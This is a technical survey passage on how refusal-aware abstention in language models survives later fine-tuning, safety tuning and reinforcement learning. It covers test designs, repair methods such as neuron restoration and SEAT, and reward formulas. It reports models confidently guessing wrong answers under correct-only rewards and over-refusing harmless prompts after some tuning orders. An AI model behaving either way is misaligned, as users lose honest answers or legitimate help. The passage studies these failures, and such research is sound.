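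Xie and colleagues found that unnecessary searching compounds over successive turns of a conversation, which suggests that single-question tests could miss some failures. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) directly rewards abstention in multi-turn conversations. Neither study shows whether abstention learned from single questions persists in a longer exchange.

### Asking the same facts in several forms

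A test grid can fill these gaps by asking about each fact in several forms, and it should also vary how the prompt permits abstention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a matched pair of prompts, one allowing "I don't know" and the other allowing only an answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) provides two instructions for multiple choice. One tells the model to abstain if it is unsure. The other tells it to abstain if none of the choices is correct, which reveals that the list may lack a right answer.

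Here is the grid for one fact, that the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died in Paris:

| Form | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Short question | "Where did Hippolyte Le Bas die?" | Abstention without permission |
| With permission | The same question, plus "Say so if you don't know" | Dependence on an instruction |
| Reworded permission | The same question, plus "If you are unsure, reply PASS" | Dependence on particular wording |
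| True or false | "Hippolyte Le Bas died in Paris", with and without an "Unknown" option | Abstention caused by the option |
| Multiple choice | Paris, Lyon, Rome or Marseille | Recognizing an answer instead of recalling it |
| Answer deleted | Nice, Lyon, Rome or Marseille, with permission to choose none | Rejecting every option |
| Long answer | "Write a paragraph about Hippolyte Le Bas, including where he died" | Admitting ignorance of one fact |
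| Relevant document | The question with a passage naming Paris | Using the document |
| Irrelevant documents | The question with passages about other architects | Relying on memory or abstaining |
| Another language | "Où est mort Hippolyte Le Bas ?" | Transfer between languages |
| Later turn | The question after five others that the model can answer | Effect of the conversation |

Each question form needs its own forced answer, except the form with the correct answer deleted, where the model should always abstain. When a question has few options, the tester should also shuffle them and repeat the question, because a lucky guess can look like knowledge. The tester needs to count abstentions by meaning, since the fixed phrase from training may not appear in a long answer or in another language.

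The comparison should then go fact by fact, because two forms can have the same abstention rate while the model abstains on different facts. Suppose a model answers 400 facts wrongly in both the short and the long form when forced. These invented counts show how often it abstained on them when it had the choice:

| | Abstains in long form | Answers in long form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on short question | 160 | 140 | 300 |
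| Answers short question | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 400 |

The abstention rate falls from 75% to 45%. Of the 300 facts on which the model abstained in the short form, only 160 carry over to the long form. McNemar's test, which Ling and colleagues also used, checks whether such a change could be chance by comparing the two cells where the forms disagree:

(140 − 20)² / (140 + 20) = 90

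A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The tester should make the same table for facts the model answers correctly in both forms, where fewer abstentions are better. Facts the model can answer in only one form belong in a separate group, because its abstention should change with the form. The tester should calculate the Refusal Index separately for each form.

Running the grid on the untuned model as well shows which differences came from tuning. If only the tuned model stops abstaining when the prompt no longer permits "I don't know", the training data probably need prompts without that permission, with "I don't know" as the target for unknown questions. If both models decline to answer questions they know when the prompt includes irrelevant documents, the search system also needs work.

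## Fine-tuning the model further on new tasks and new facts

Developers usually train a model further after it has learned to abstain. They may teach it a company's records, a new question format or a safety policy, usually with data that contain no abstentions. Most experiments on the effects of such training start from open chat models like Llama 3, which already abstained at release. These experiments show how fragile abstention is in general, but only one study below, on safety tuning, applies refusal-aware tuning first and then trains the model on something else.

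### Losing abstention while learning a task

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA and tracked its abstention on FalseQA, which contains both questions with false premises and answerable ones. Abstention fell sharply during this training, but much of it returned within 60 weight updates after they switched to refusal-aware tuning. They argue that this quick recovery suggests the model had kept its information about which questions it could answer and had only stopped expressing it.

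They also trained probes to separate answerable from unanswerable FalseQA questions. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model's activations did this well at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without adjustment, so the fine-tuning had barely changed how the activations encode the difference.

The probe result is the stronger evidence. Sixty updates may also be enough to teach a model to abstain more on every question, and the scores after full retraining suggest that this explains part of the effect.

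### Restoring selected neurons

If the information survives, a developer may not need to retrain the whole model. Shi and colleagues developed a repair called Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, in which a neuron means one row of a weight matrix. It has five steps:

1. Take 128 abstention examples and 128 examples from the new task. For each neuron, calculate the average squared gradient of the loss on each set. A high value means that small changes to the neuron's weights would strongly affect the loss.
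2. Rank the neurons in each weight matrix by r = s_abs × log(s_abs / s_task), where s_abs and s_task are the two averages. The score is high for neurons that matter for abstention but not for the task. Keep the top half.
3. Measure how far fine-tuning moved the kept neurons in each layer, relative to their original size. Select the 40% of layers that moved most. About 20% of the model's parameters remain.
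4. Set these neurons back to their values from before the fine-tuning.
5. Adjust the restored neurons to work alongside the others, which still carry the new task's changes.

The last step tries to bring each layer's output on the abstention examples back to what it was originally. For every unrestored weight k, it adds this correction to the restored weights:

c_k = (w_k,new − w_k,old) / [H⁻¹]_kk × (column k of H⁻¹)

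H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the difference between the current and original outputs curves as the weights change. Its inverse shows how to spread a correction for weight k over the other weights.

The repair took about four minutes on one GPU. Refusal-aware retraining took about nine and used 5,000 examples.

The main score in the paper is F1 for detecting unanswerable questions, which is a poor guide here. On a set with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that always abstains scores 67%. But the paper also gives the gap g between the abstention rates on the two kinds. If the set is evenly split, F1 and g together determine the abstention rate on unanswerable questions:

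a = F1 × (1 − g) / (2 × (1 − F1))

The rate on answerable questions is then a − g. The table uses this formula for FalseQA and for KUQ, whose unanswerable questions have no definite answer. The average gap covers all five of the paper's test sets.

| Treatment after HotpotQA tuning | Average gap | FalseQA: unanswerable / answerable | KUQ: unanswerable / answerable | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
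| None | 31 points | 50% / 26% | 54% / 4% | 30.7% |
| Refusal-aware retraining | 33 points | 86% / 65% | 95% / 41% | 27.1% |
| Rehearsal | 6 points | 99% / 97% | 100% / 88% | 29.2% |
| Neuron restoration | 43 points | 89% / 71% | 92% / 30% | 30.3% |

Neuron restoration gave the widest average gap with almost no loss of task accuracy, but it also made the model decline many more questions that it should have answered. On FalseQA, the set used for the probes, it narrowed the gap from 23 to 18 points. Retraining also increased these unnecessary refusals and slightly narrowed the FalseQA gap, so a higher F1 on FalseQA is not evidence that the model became better at choosing when to abstain.

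Unlike the other treatments, rehearsal takes place during task training, by mixing a small share of "I don't know" examples into the data. The model then declined nearly every question in both test sets but answered HotpotQA questions almost as accurately as before. It probably learned to answer questions that resembled HotpotQA and to decline the rest.

The best competing method, ORPO, trains the model to prefer one reply over another and reached an average gap of 40 points with 9,000 examples. After fine-tuning on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, neuron restoration again did best, with a gap of 46 points, compared with 44 for ORPO and 35 without treatment. Refusal-aware retraining reduced the gap to 24.

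The choice of neurons accounts for only part of the benefit. When the researchers restored the same number of neurons at random and kept the correction step, the gap still rose by about half as much as with the full method, on both HotpotQA and MedMCQA. When they restored the selected neurons without the correction, it rose by only 2 points on HotpotQA. The results are stronger evidence that the old weights can be used to repair the model than that a distinct group of "honesty neurons" exists.

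### Memorizing new records

Shen and colleagues studied a harsher kind of training, in which Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to memorize three collections of facts: 20 invented contracts from PISTOL, 200 invented authors from TOFU, and news events from the first half of 2025. They then asked the models 187 questions about things that do not exist, such as "What is the lifespan of a mythical creature from RYFUNOP?" They had checked before the training that both models could abstain on such questions.

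The table shows how often each model still abstained, as judged by people.

| Training method | Llama3: PISTOL | Llama3: TOFU | Llama3: news | Qwen2.5: PISTOL | Qwen2.5: TOFU | Qwen2.5: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% | 13% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| R-Tuning | 1% | 2% | 0% | 5% | 19% | 7% |
| Replay | 81% | 49% | 65% | 64% | 73% | 78% |
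| SEAT | 95% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Every method in the table taught the model the new facts, with recall of at least 97%. Full fine-tuning on a few hundred contract questions eliminated abstention on a completely different subject.

The R-Tuning row shows that R-Tuning did not protect the caution these models already had, but it does not measure how durable R-Tuning's own effect is. Shen and colleagues used R-Tuning as one of several ways to handle the update. They did not first use it to teach a model to abstain and then test whether the abstention survived. R-Tuning also appends "I am unsure" to an answer, while the judges looked for a reply that clearly admitted ignorance instead of answering.

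Replay, which mixed in one abstention example for every new fact, protected much of the original behaviour, but the result varied with the model and the data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier behaviour, never kept abstention above 15%.

A learned habit of answering every question explains these losses better than interference between similar names, which Kaplan and colleagues found to damage stored facts. Training on real news events also reduced abstention to zero, even though those events have little in common with creatures from RYFUNOP.

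### Sparse updates and swapped entities

SEAT, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, tries to prevent the loss during the update. It needs no abstention examples.

First, it chooses 80% of the model's weights at random and freezes them. At each step, training changes only the rest:

θ_new = θ − η × m × ∇L

Here θ stands for the weights, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The mask m is 1 for a trainable weight and 0 for a frozen one.

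Second, it makes a copy of every training example and replaces the subject's name with an invented one. On these copies, a penalty keeps the new model's predictions close to those of the original:

L = L_facts + γ × KL(p_original ‖ p_new)

L_facts is the ordinary loss on the new facts, and γ is the strength of the penalty, which was 1 throughout. The KL divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions move apart.

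A model that memorizes an address for one contract may learn to give an address for any contract. The researchers asked their models for the delivery address in a contract they had not been trained on, between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd. The fully fine-tuned model replied "953 Aupudl Street." The model trained with sparse updates alone gave an address in Brussels. The model trained with both parts of SEAT replied that it had no information about such a contract.

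Shen and colleagues motivate the method with a bound that links lost abstention to movement in the activations:

|A(θ) − A(θ₀)| ≤ C × average of ‖h_θ(q) − h_θ₀(q)‖

A measures the tendency to abstain on unknown questions, θ₀ is the original weights, and h(q) is the final-layer activation for question q. C is a constant that depends on the output layer and on how smoothly A responds to small changes. Under the bound, a model cannot lose much abstention unless its activations on unknown questions change substantially. Activations can also change substantially in a direction that does not affect abstention.

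The researchers also prove that freezing weights tightens the limit on this movement if the learning rate stays the same. But in their experiments, they doubled the learning rate for sparse training on Llama3 and tripled it on Qwen2.5. If the gradient is spread evenly over the weights, freezing 80% of them shortens it to √0.2, or 45%, of its length. The limit on each step would then be 89% of the usual one for Llama3 and 134% for Qwen2.5, so the proof does not explain why the method worked so well on Qwen2.5. Better evidence comes from measurements on Llama3, where the activations for unseen questions moved less as the researchers froze more weights, and abstention was highest with 80% frozen.

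Both parts contribute. For Llama3 trained on PISTOL, the abstention score was 0.630 with the swapped-name penalty alone, 0.806 with sparse updates alone and 0.954 with both. Freezing the weights that mattered most for abstention, instead of a random selection, raised the sparse-only score to 0.905. But the researchers identified those weights using the same 187 questions they tested on, so this figure is probably too high. With the penalty added, every way of choosing the weights scored about 0.95.

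The models still answered 99% of well-known factual questions correctly, so SEAT did not achieve this by making them decline everything. A model trained on PISTOL also abstained on questions about TOFU's authors, and a model trained on TOFU abstained on PISTOL's questions, in 91% to 96% of cases.

However, these tests are close to what the penalty trains. The invented names in the copied examples came from the same random procedures that the makers of PISTOL and TOFU used, and the 187 main questions are also about invented things. For ordinary unknown questions, such as the Farrell question, the paper gives individual examples but no abstention rate.

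### Lost signal or lost expression

Shen and colleagues also examined the models' activations and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion to Shi's. They calculated principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, from the 187 questions about nonexistent things, then plotted other inputs along these directions. In the original Llama3, well-known facts were separate from the invented material in PISTOL and TOFU. After full fine-tuning on PISTOL, the well-known facts, the newly learned contracts and the still unknown TOFU authors all overlapped.

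The difference in training could explain some of this. Shen's models memorized their data almost perfectly and stopped abstaining altogether. By the estimates above, Shi's model still abstained on about half of the unanswerable questions after HotpotQA tuning, so it had lost less of this behavior.

The two studies also used different kinds of questions. A false premise about a real subject can conflict with facts the model still holds, whereas the model has no facts about an invented author to compare with the question. Neither study tested its activations on ordinary questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

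The methods of analysis probably matter most. A supervised probe is trained to find any direction that separates two labelled groups. Principal component analysis finds the directions of largest variation without using the labels, and these may reflect topic or phrasing. Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first two range from −10 to 10 for all questions, while the third is 1 for known questions and −1 for unknown ones. A plot of the two largest components would show complete overlap, but a probe would separate the groups perfectly. Shen's plots therefore do not show that the signal has gone.

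A probe's success can also mislead, because the probe may be picking up the wording of false-premise questions instead of anything the model uses to judge whether it can answer. The original model's probe also works on the tuned model, but this does not rule out the problem, since both models receive the same wording.

Other work supports the idea that models often fail to act on information they have. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten instruction-tuned models just before they began to reply, comparing the score of the most likely first token of an answer with that of the most likely first token of an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small classifier that read the model components behind this preference chose correctly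 between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the preference itself did. These results show that the failure is common, but not that further training causes it, because the study did not compare models before and after fine-tuning. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports similar evidence from probes after reinforcement learning.

On balance, fine-tuning seems to damage a model's ability to express ignorance more than its internal signal of ignorance, at least for unanswerable questions. Nobody has properly tested this for unknown questions.

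Researchers could compare how new tasks and new facts affect abstention by starting from a single model that has had refusal-aware tuning, training one copy on HotpotQA and making another memorize new records. They would test both copies on known and unknown questions matched in subject and wording, labeling the questions separately for each copy based on its answers when forced to respond. On each copy, they would test a probe trained before the update and a new one trained after it, using subjects absent from the probes' training data. Finally, they would shift the activations along the direction each probe had found to see whether abstention returned only on the unknown questions.

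| Old probe | New probe | Effect of shifting activations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the questions | Separates them | Abstention returns on unknown questions only | The signal is intact and its expression is lost |
| Fails | Separates them | Abstention returns only along the new direction | The signal has moved |
| Fails | Fails | No selective effect | No linear signal remains |

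If the old probe succeeds but shifting the activations has no effect, the probe has probably detected a feature that does not affect whether the model answers.

### Safety tuning and the order of training

Many developers also train a model to decline harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined this safety training with refusal-aware tuning and tested both orders. It used CRaFT for the refusal-aware tuning and FalseReject for the safety training. FalseReject trains a model to refuse unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

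They prepared the models to analyze activations, but their results also directly test persistence. The table shows the outcomes on Natural Questions and the share of harmless prompts that the models refused in XSTest, a safety test.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 27% | 42% | 31% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal-aware | 18% | 21% | 63% | 60% |
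| Llama-3-8B | Refusal-aware, then safety | 24% | 35% | 41% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | Safety, then refusal-aware | 9% | 9% | 82% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 13% | 52% | 35% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal-aware | 16% | 30% | 54% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal-aware, then safety | 16% | 29% | 54% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety, then refusal-aware | 13% | 14% | 74% | 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None added | 26% | 34% | 40% | 83% |
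| Gemma-2-9B | Refusal-aware | 20% | 24% | 55% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Refusal-aware, then safety | 25% | 15% | 59% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Safety, then refusal-aware | 13% | 12% | 75% | 84% |

In Llama, the later safety tuning undid about two thirds of the reduction in wrong answers. In Qwen it changed almost nothing, and in Gemma it reduced wrong answers further. All three models were tuned on the same data in the same order, so a developer cannot assume that abstention will persist in one model because it did in another. The paper's rates for refusal-aware Llama add up to 102%, but the changes in that model are far larger than this error.

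All three models did worse when refusal-aware tuning came after safety tuning. They answered few questions correctly and refused most of the harmless prompts. Llama refused 12% of harmless prompts after safety tuning and 75% after the refusal-aware tuning that followed. Its MMLU score fell to 47%, compared with 62% for the other order. Son and colleagues therefore recommend teaching abstention first and safety second. Shuffling the two datasets together gave fewer correct answers than this order in every model.

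A shared mechanism may explain why each kind of training affects the other. The researchers wrote 213 groups of four similar prompts. Each group contained two requests that a model should decline, one about something invented and one that was unsafe, and an acceptable version of each. For each kind of refusal, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between the prompts to decline and their acceptable versions, which gave one direction for lack of knowledge and another for safety.

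The cosine similarity between the two directions, at the layer where it was highest, ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The component they shared favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The specific reasons, such as missing information or illegality, separated clearly only in the last layers. Adding either direction to the activations generally made the models refuse acceptable requests more often, though the size of the effect varied considerably between models.

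The overlap was uneven. A probe trained to recognize safety refusals also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but a probe trained on the knowledge cases classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where chance is 50%. Safety training may therefore influence abstention through the shared component, although the researchers did not test this link. Their knowledge cases involve invented or unverifiable things, so the overlap may be smaller for ordinary unknown questions.

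### Confidence thresholds after repeated fine-tuning

Selective answering does not require teaching a model to say "I don't know", but it depends on a confidence score that fine-tuning can also distort. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained five models on a sequence of tasks, mostly classification and multiple choice. They used conformal prediction, which gives every answer whose probability is above a threshold instead of a single answer. The tester chooses the threshold so that this set includes the right answer 90% of the time.

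The paper calls this rate "coverage", but "inclusion rate" is clearer here because the rate differs from the share of questions a model answers.

With the old threshold, the inclusion rate fell much faster than accuracy. In the worst case, Llama-3 8B's inclusion rate dropped from 92% to 61%, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Across all the classification sequences, the inclusion rate fell by an average of about 21 points and accuracy by about 5.

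Stable accuracy is less impressive in some of the examples. After training on movie-review sentiment, the small model Pythia-1.4B lost 53 points of inclusion on MNLI, a task with three possible labels. Its accuracy changed by only two points, but it had started at 30%, slightly below chance, so it had little room to fall. The Llama-3 results are more convincing because the same pattern appeared in a stronger model across seven sequences.

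Ten standard methods for preventing forgetting did not solve the problem. On the hardest sequence, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama-3 8B's inclusion rate by 33 points. Replaying 5% of the earlier data reduced the loss in accuracy from 8.3 to 1.7 points, but the inclusion rate still fell by 23 points.

Choosing a new threshold worked much better. Shihab and colleagues kept 200 labelled examples from each task out of training and used them to reset that task's threshold after every update, which reduced the loss of inclusion to 1.8 points. Using a single threshold for all tasks left a loss of 5.6 points, because it guarantees the inclusion rate only on average across tasks.

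A new threshold can restore the inclusion rate simply by letting more answers into each set. A product that responds only when the set contains a single answer will then abstain more often. The developer should therefore also check how many questions the product still answers and the AUROC of its confidence score.

### Choosing a safeguard

Some methods protect stored facts and might protect abstention too, though nobody has shown that they do. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which saves a copy of the model early in training and penalizes later predictions that differ from the copy's. This cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. EWC, LoRA and other limits on the weights left accuracy on known facts at 78% to 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. EWC also failed to protect abstention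 in Shen's experiments, which suggests that constraining a model's predictions works better than penalizing changes in its weights. SEAT's random freezing is a partial exception, since it preserved most abstention even without the penalty on predictions.

If the update does not need to teach new facts, the developer can train only the attention layers, which pass information between positions in a text. In Kaplan's experiment, a model trained this way learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and kept 93% accuracy on the known ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* proposes another way to reduce wrong answers, by adding a small number of known facts late in training.

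A developer who controls the new data can edit it instead. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the model's behaviour. For four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers selected the 2.5% of examples with the strongest estimated effect on abstention. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small and inconsistent effects. Replacing their answers with abstentions consistently raised abstention on unanswerable questions, and replacing them with direct answers lowered it.

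One selected prompt asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original answer compared them confidently. Removing one such example leaves many others that teach the same habit, but rewriting its answer teaches the opposite habit. The gains were largest on the types of unanswerable questions used to select the examples, and the researchers found no systematic loss of precision.

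These options need different materials and have different drawbacks:

| Option | Extra data | Original weights | Extra training | Known side effects or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-aware retraining after the update | About 5,000 labelled questions | No | A second training run | More over-refusal; 3.6 points lower HotpotQA accuracy |
| Replay during the update | Abstention examples, up to one per new fact | No | A longer run | Near-total abstention in one study, partial protection in another |
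| Neuron restoration | 128 abstention and 128 task examples | Yes | None, but it needs gradients | More over-refusal; over 40% of KUQ's added abstentions were on answerable questions |
| SEAT | None | Yes, during training | Extra passes over copied examples | Share of frozen weights needs tuning; 2 points lower on a mathematics test |
| Self-distillation | Some known facts for the first pass | Only an early copy | Extra passes through the saved copy | Effect on abstention unmeasured |
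| Attention-only training | None | No | None | Learns almost no new facts; effect on abstention unmeasured |
| Rewriting selected answers | About 300 target questions and access to the new training data | Yes, to restart training | Influence estimates and a new run | Effect sometimes fades during training |
| New confidence threshold | About 200 labelled examples per task | No | None | Needs a confidence score; the product may answer fewer questions |

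SEAT has the best evidence for preserving abstention when an update must teach new facts, although its tests covered only invented subjects. If an update has already weakened abstention, neuron restoration is the repair that takes the least work for a developer who kept the old weights. A developer who has only the updated model can retrain it or set a new threshold on a confidence score. Setting a new threshold is the safer first step because it leaves the model unchanged.

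## Further training with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to copy written ones, so the effect of reinforcement learning on abstention depends on how the reward treats "I don't know" compared with a guess.

### Paying only for correct answers

Developers who train models on mathematics or code often give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a chance p of being right then scores p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so even a guess with a 5% chance of success scores better on average than "I don't know". Deducting a point for every failure still favors answering if abstaining also counts as a failure. Answering then scores 2p − 1 on average, which is 2p more than the −1 for abstaining.

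GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, samples several replies to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Suppose only right answers earn a reward, and a group of eight replies contains one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention. Training makes the right answer more probable and the other seven replies less probable, without distinguishing the abstention from the wrong answers. If the group contains no right answer, all eight replies score 0 and the model learns nothing from them, so this reward never directly discourages abstention on questions the model always gets wrong. The model stops abstaining on those questions because it learns to answer questions where guesses sometimes succeed and generalizes that behavior.

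### Setting a price for wrong answers

Now suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. Answering pays when its expected reward is above zero:

p − k(1 − p) > 0, so p > k/(1 + k)

With k = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with k = 3 when it is more than 75% likely.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, k = 1 | Expected reward, k = 3 |
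|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A developer who wants a threshold t can rearrange the formula to get the penalty, k = t/(1 − t). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating this penalty in a test's instructions. It lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.

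Some developers adjust the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty for wrong answers, as in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026). If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses k, and abstaining earns a, the model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its probability of being correct exceeds (a + k)/(1 + k). With or without a reward for abstaining, a fixed penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and coverage, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out.

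### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much less often models abstain after training that rewards only correct answers. They trained four models on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a predecessor of GRPO. With each problem, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

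Abstention on unanswerable questions fell in all four models after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 30% to 8% on UMWP, a set of word problems that people had made unanswerable. The models' average abstention rates were already low before training, between 0% and about 20%. The test also counted only an exact "I don't know" in the answer box, so it would have missed a reply that explained the problem in other words.

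The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a point. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by altering real problems. One original problem asks which number was erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, given the average of the remaining numbers. The altered version omits the starting point, so it has no single answer. The model with ordinary training assumed a list of 18 numbers and answered 37, while the model with mixed training replied "I don't know".

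The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mixture. The last column averages the paper's five sets of answerable problems.

| Model | UMWP: abstains | New altered problems: abstains | SelfAware: abstains | Accuracy on answerable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
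| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on average. The largest drops, 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models, were on a competition set of only 40 problems.

The mixture barely changed the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but when 30% of the problems were unanswerable, the model abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that a model already produces, so a model that almost never writes "I don't know" will rarely earn the reward for it. Adding unanswerable problems gives the model more chances to earn that reward, but it also lowers accuracy further in some models. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

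### From mathematics to facts

Shi, Zhao and Song conclude from the strong results on SelfAware, whose questions are not about mathematics, that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, but they tested no answerable factual questions. They used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, and all five of their answerable sets were mathematics. A model that solved mathematics problems and said "I don't know" to everything else would score 100% on SelfAware. Rehearsal had much the same effect in the HotpotQA experiment.

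The evidence within mathematics is better. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 81% of UMWP's unanswerable problems while solving 88% of the answerable grade-school problems in GSM8K, so it clearly distinguished the two kinds. Its abstention may still depend on the added instruction, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

The reward also gives a model no credit for answering "I don't know" to an answerable problem, which earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. *Abstain-R1* likewise rewards abstention only when a question is unanswerable, as does Zhou, Jin and colleagues' training on temporal questions.

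A model may still get more reward by abstaining when it can't distinguish answerable problems from unanswerable ones. Suppose it estimates that a problem has probability u of being unanswerable, and that it would solve an answerable one with probability q. The expected reward is u for abstaining and (1 − u)q for answering. If u is 10%, abstaining is better only when q is below about 11%. If u is 50%, abstaining is never worse than answering. A higher share of unanswerable problems can therefore make a model abstain on hard problems it sometimes solves, which fits the growing loss of accuracy.

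### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and many developers train them with rewards for correct answers. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. The drop also occurred in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made the models more accurate.

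The developers made both reasoning models in these pairs by supervised training on reasoning written by other models, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open model with a checkpoint released after each training stage, provides this section's closest test of whether abstention gained in earlier training survives reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised abstention in most of the benchmark's six scenarios, though not when a question lacked necessary context. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following then lowered abstention. However, Tülu's earlier training was general, and no experiment here applies refusal-aware tuning and then rewards correct answers.

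Allowing more reasoning did not improve abstention either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model became more accurate, but it abstained just as often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another. Its reasoning often included expressions of doubt before it gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

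Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison on pairs of reasoning and instruction-tuned models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They told every model that information might be missing. The reasoning models were still worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining, mainly because of four of the six pairs. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify the missing information, but continued reasoning afterward.

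The researchers then trained four reasoning models with a reward that penalized reasoning beyond that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on other benchmarks.

Raising the reasoning level of OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 also made it abstain less in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which gave models an image and an instruction for a robot. The six leading models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that mentioned a missing object, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects. The GPT-5.4 experiment varied the amount of reasoning, not the training, so it supports the finding about longer thinking more than the one about reinforcement learning.

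Reinforcement learning can also encourage a model to guess in tasks far from its training data. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training on GSM8K, which involves no software tools, made a model more likely to invent tool calls when no suitable tool was available.

### TruthRL's three-valued reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the penalty k = 1, which makes 50% the threshold for answering. It trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. It compared this reward with a binary one that gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers, and with the replacement form of R-Tuning. The table gives averages over the four sets when the models had no documents to consult. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

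| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |
| Llama3.1-8B | None added | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
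| Llama3.1-8B | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
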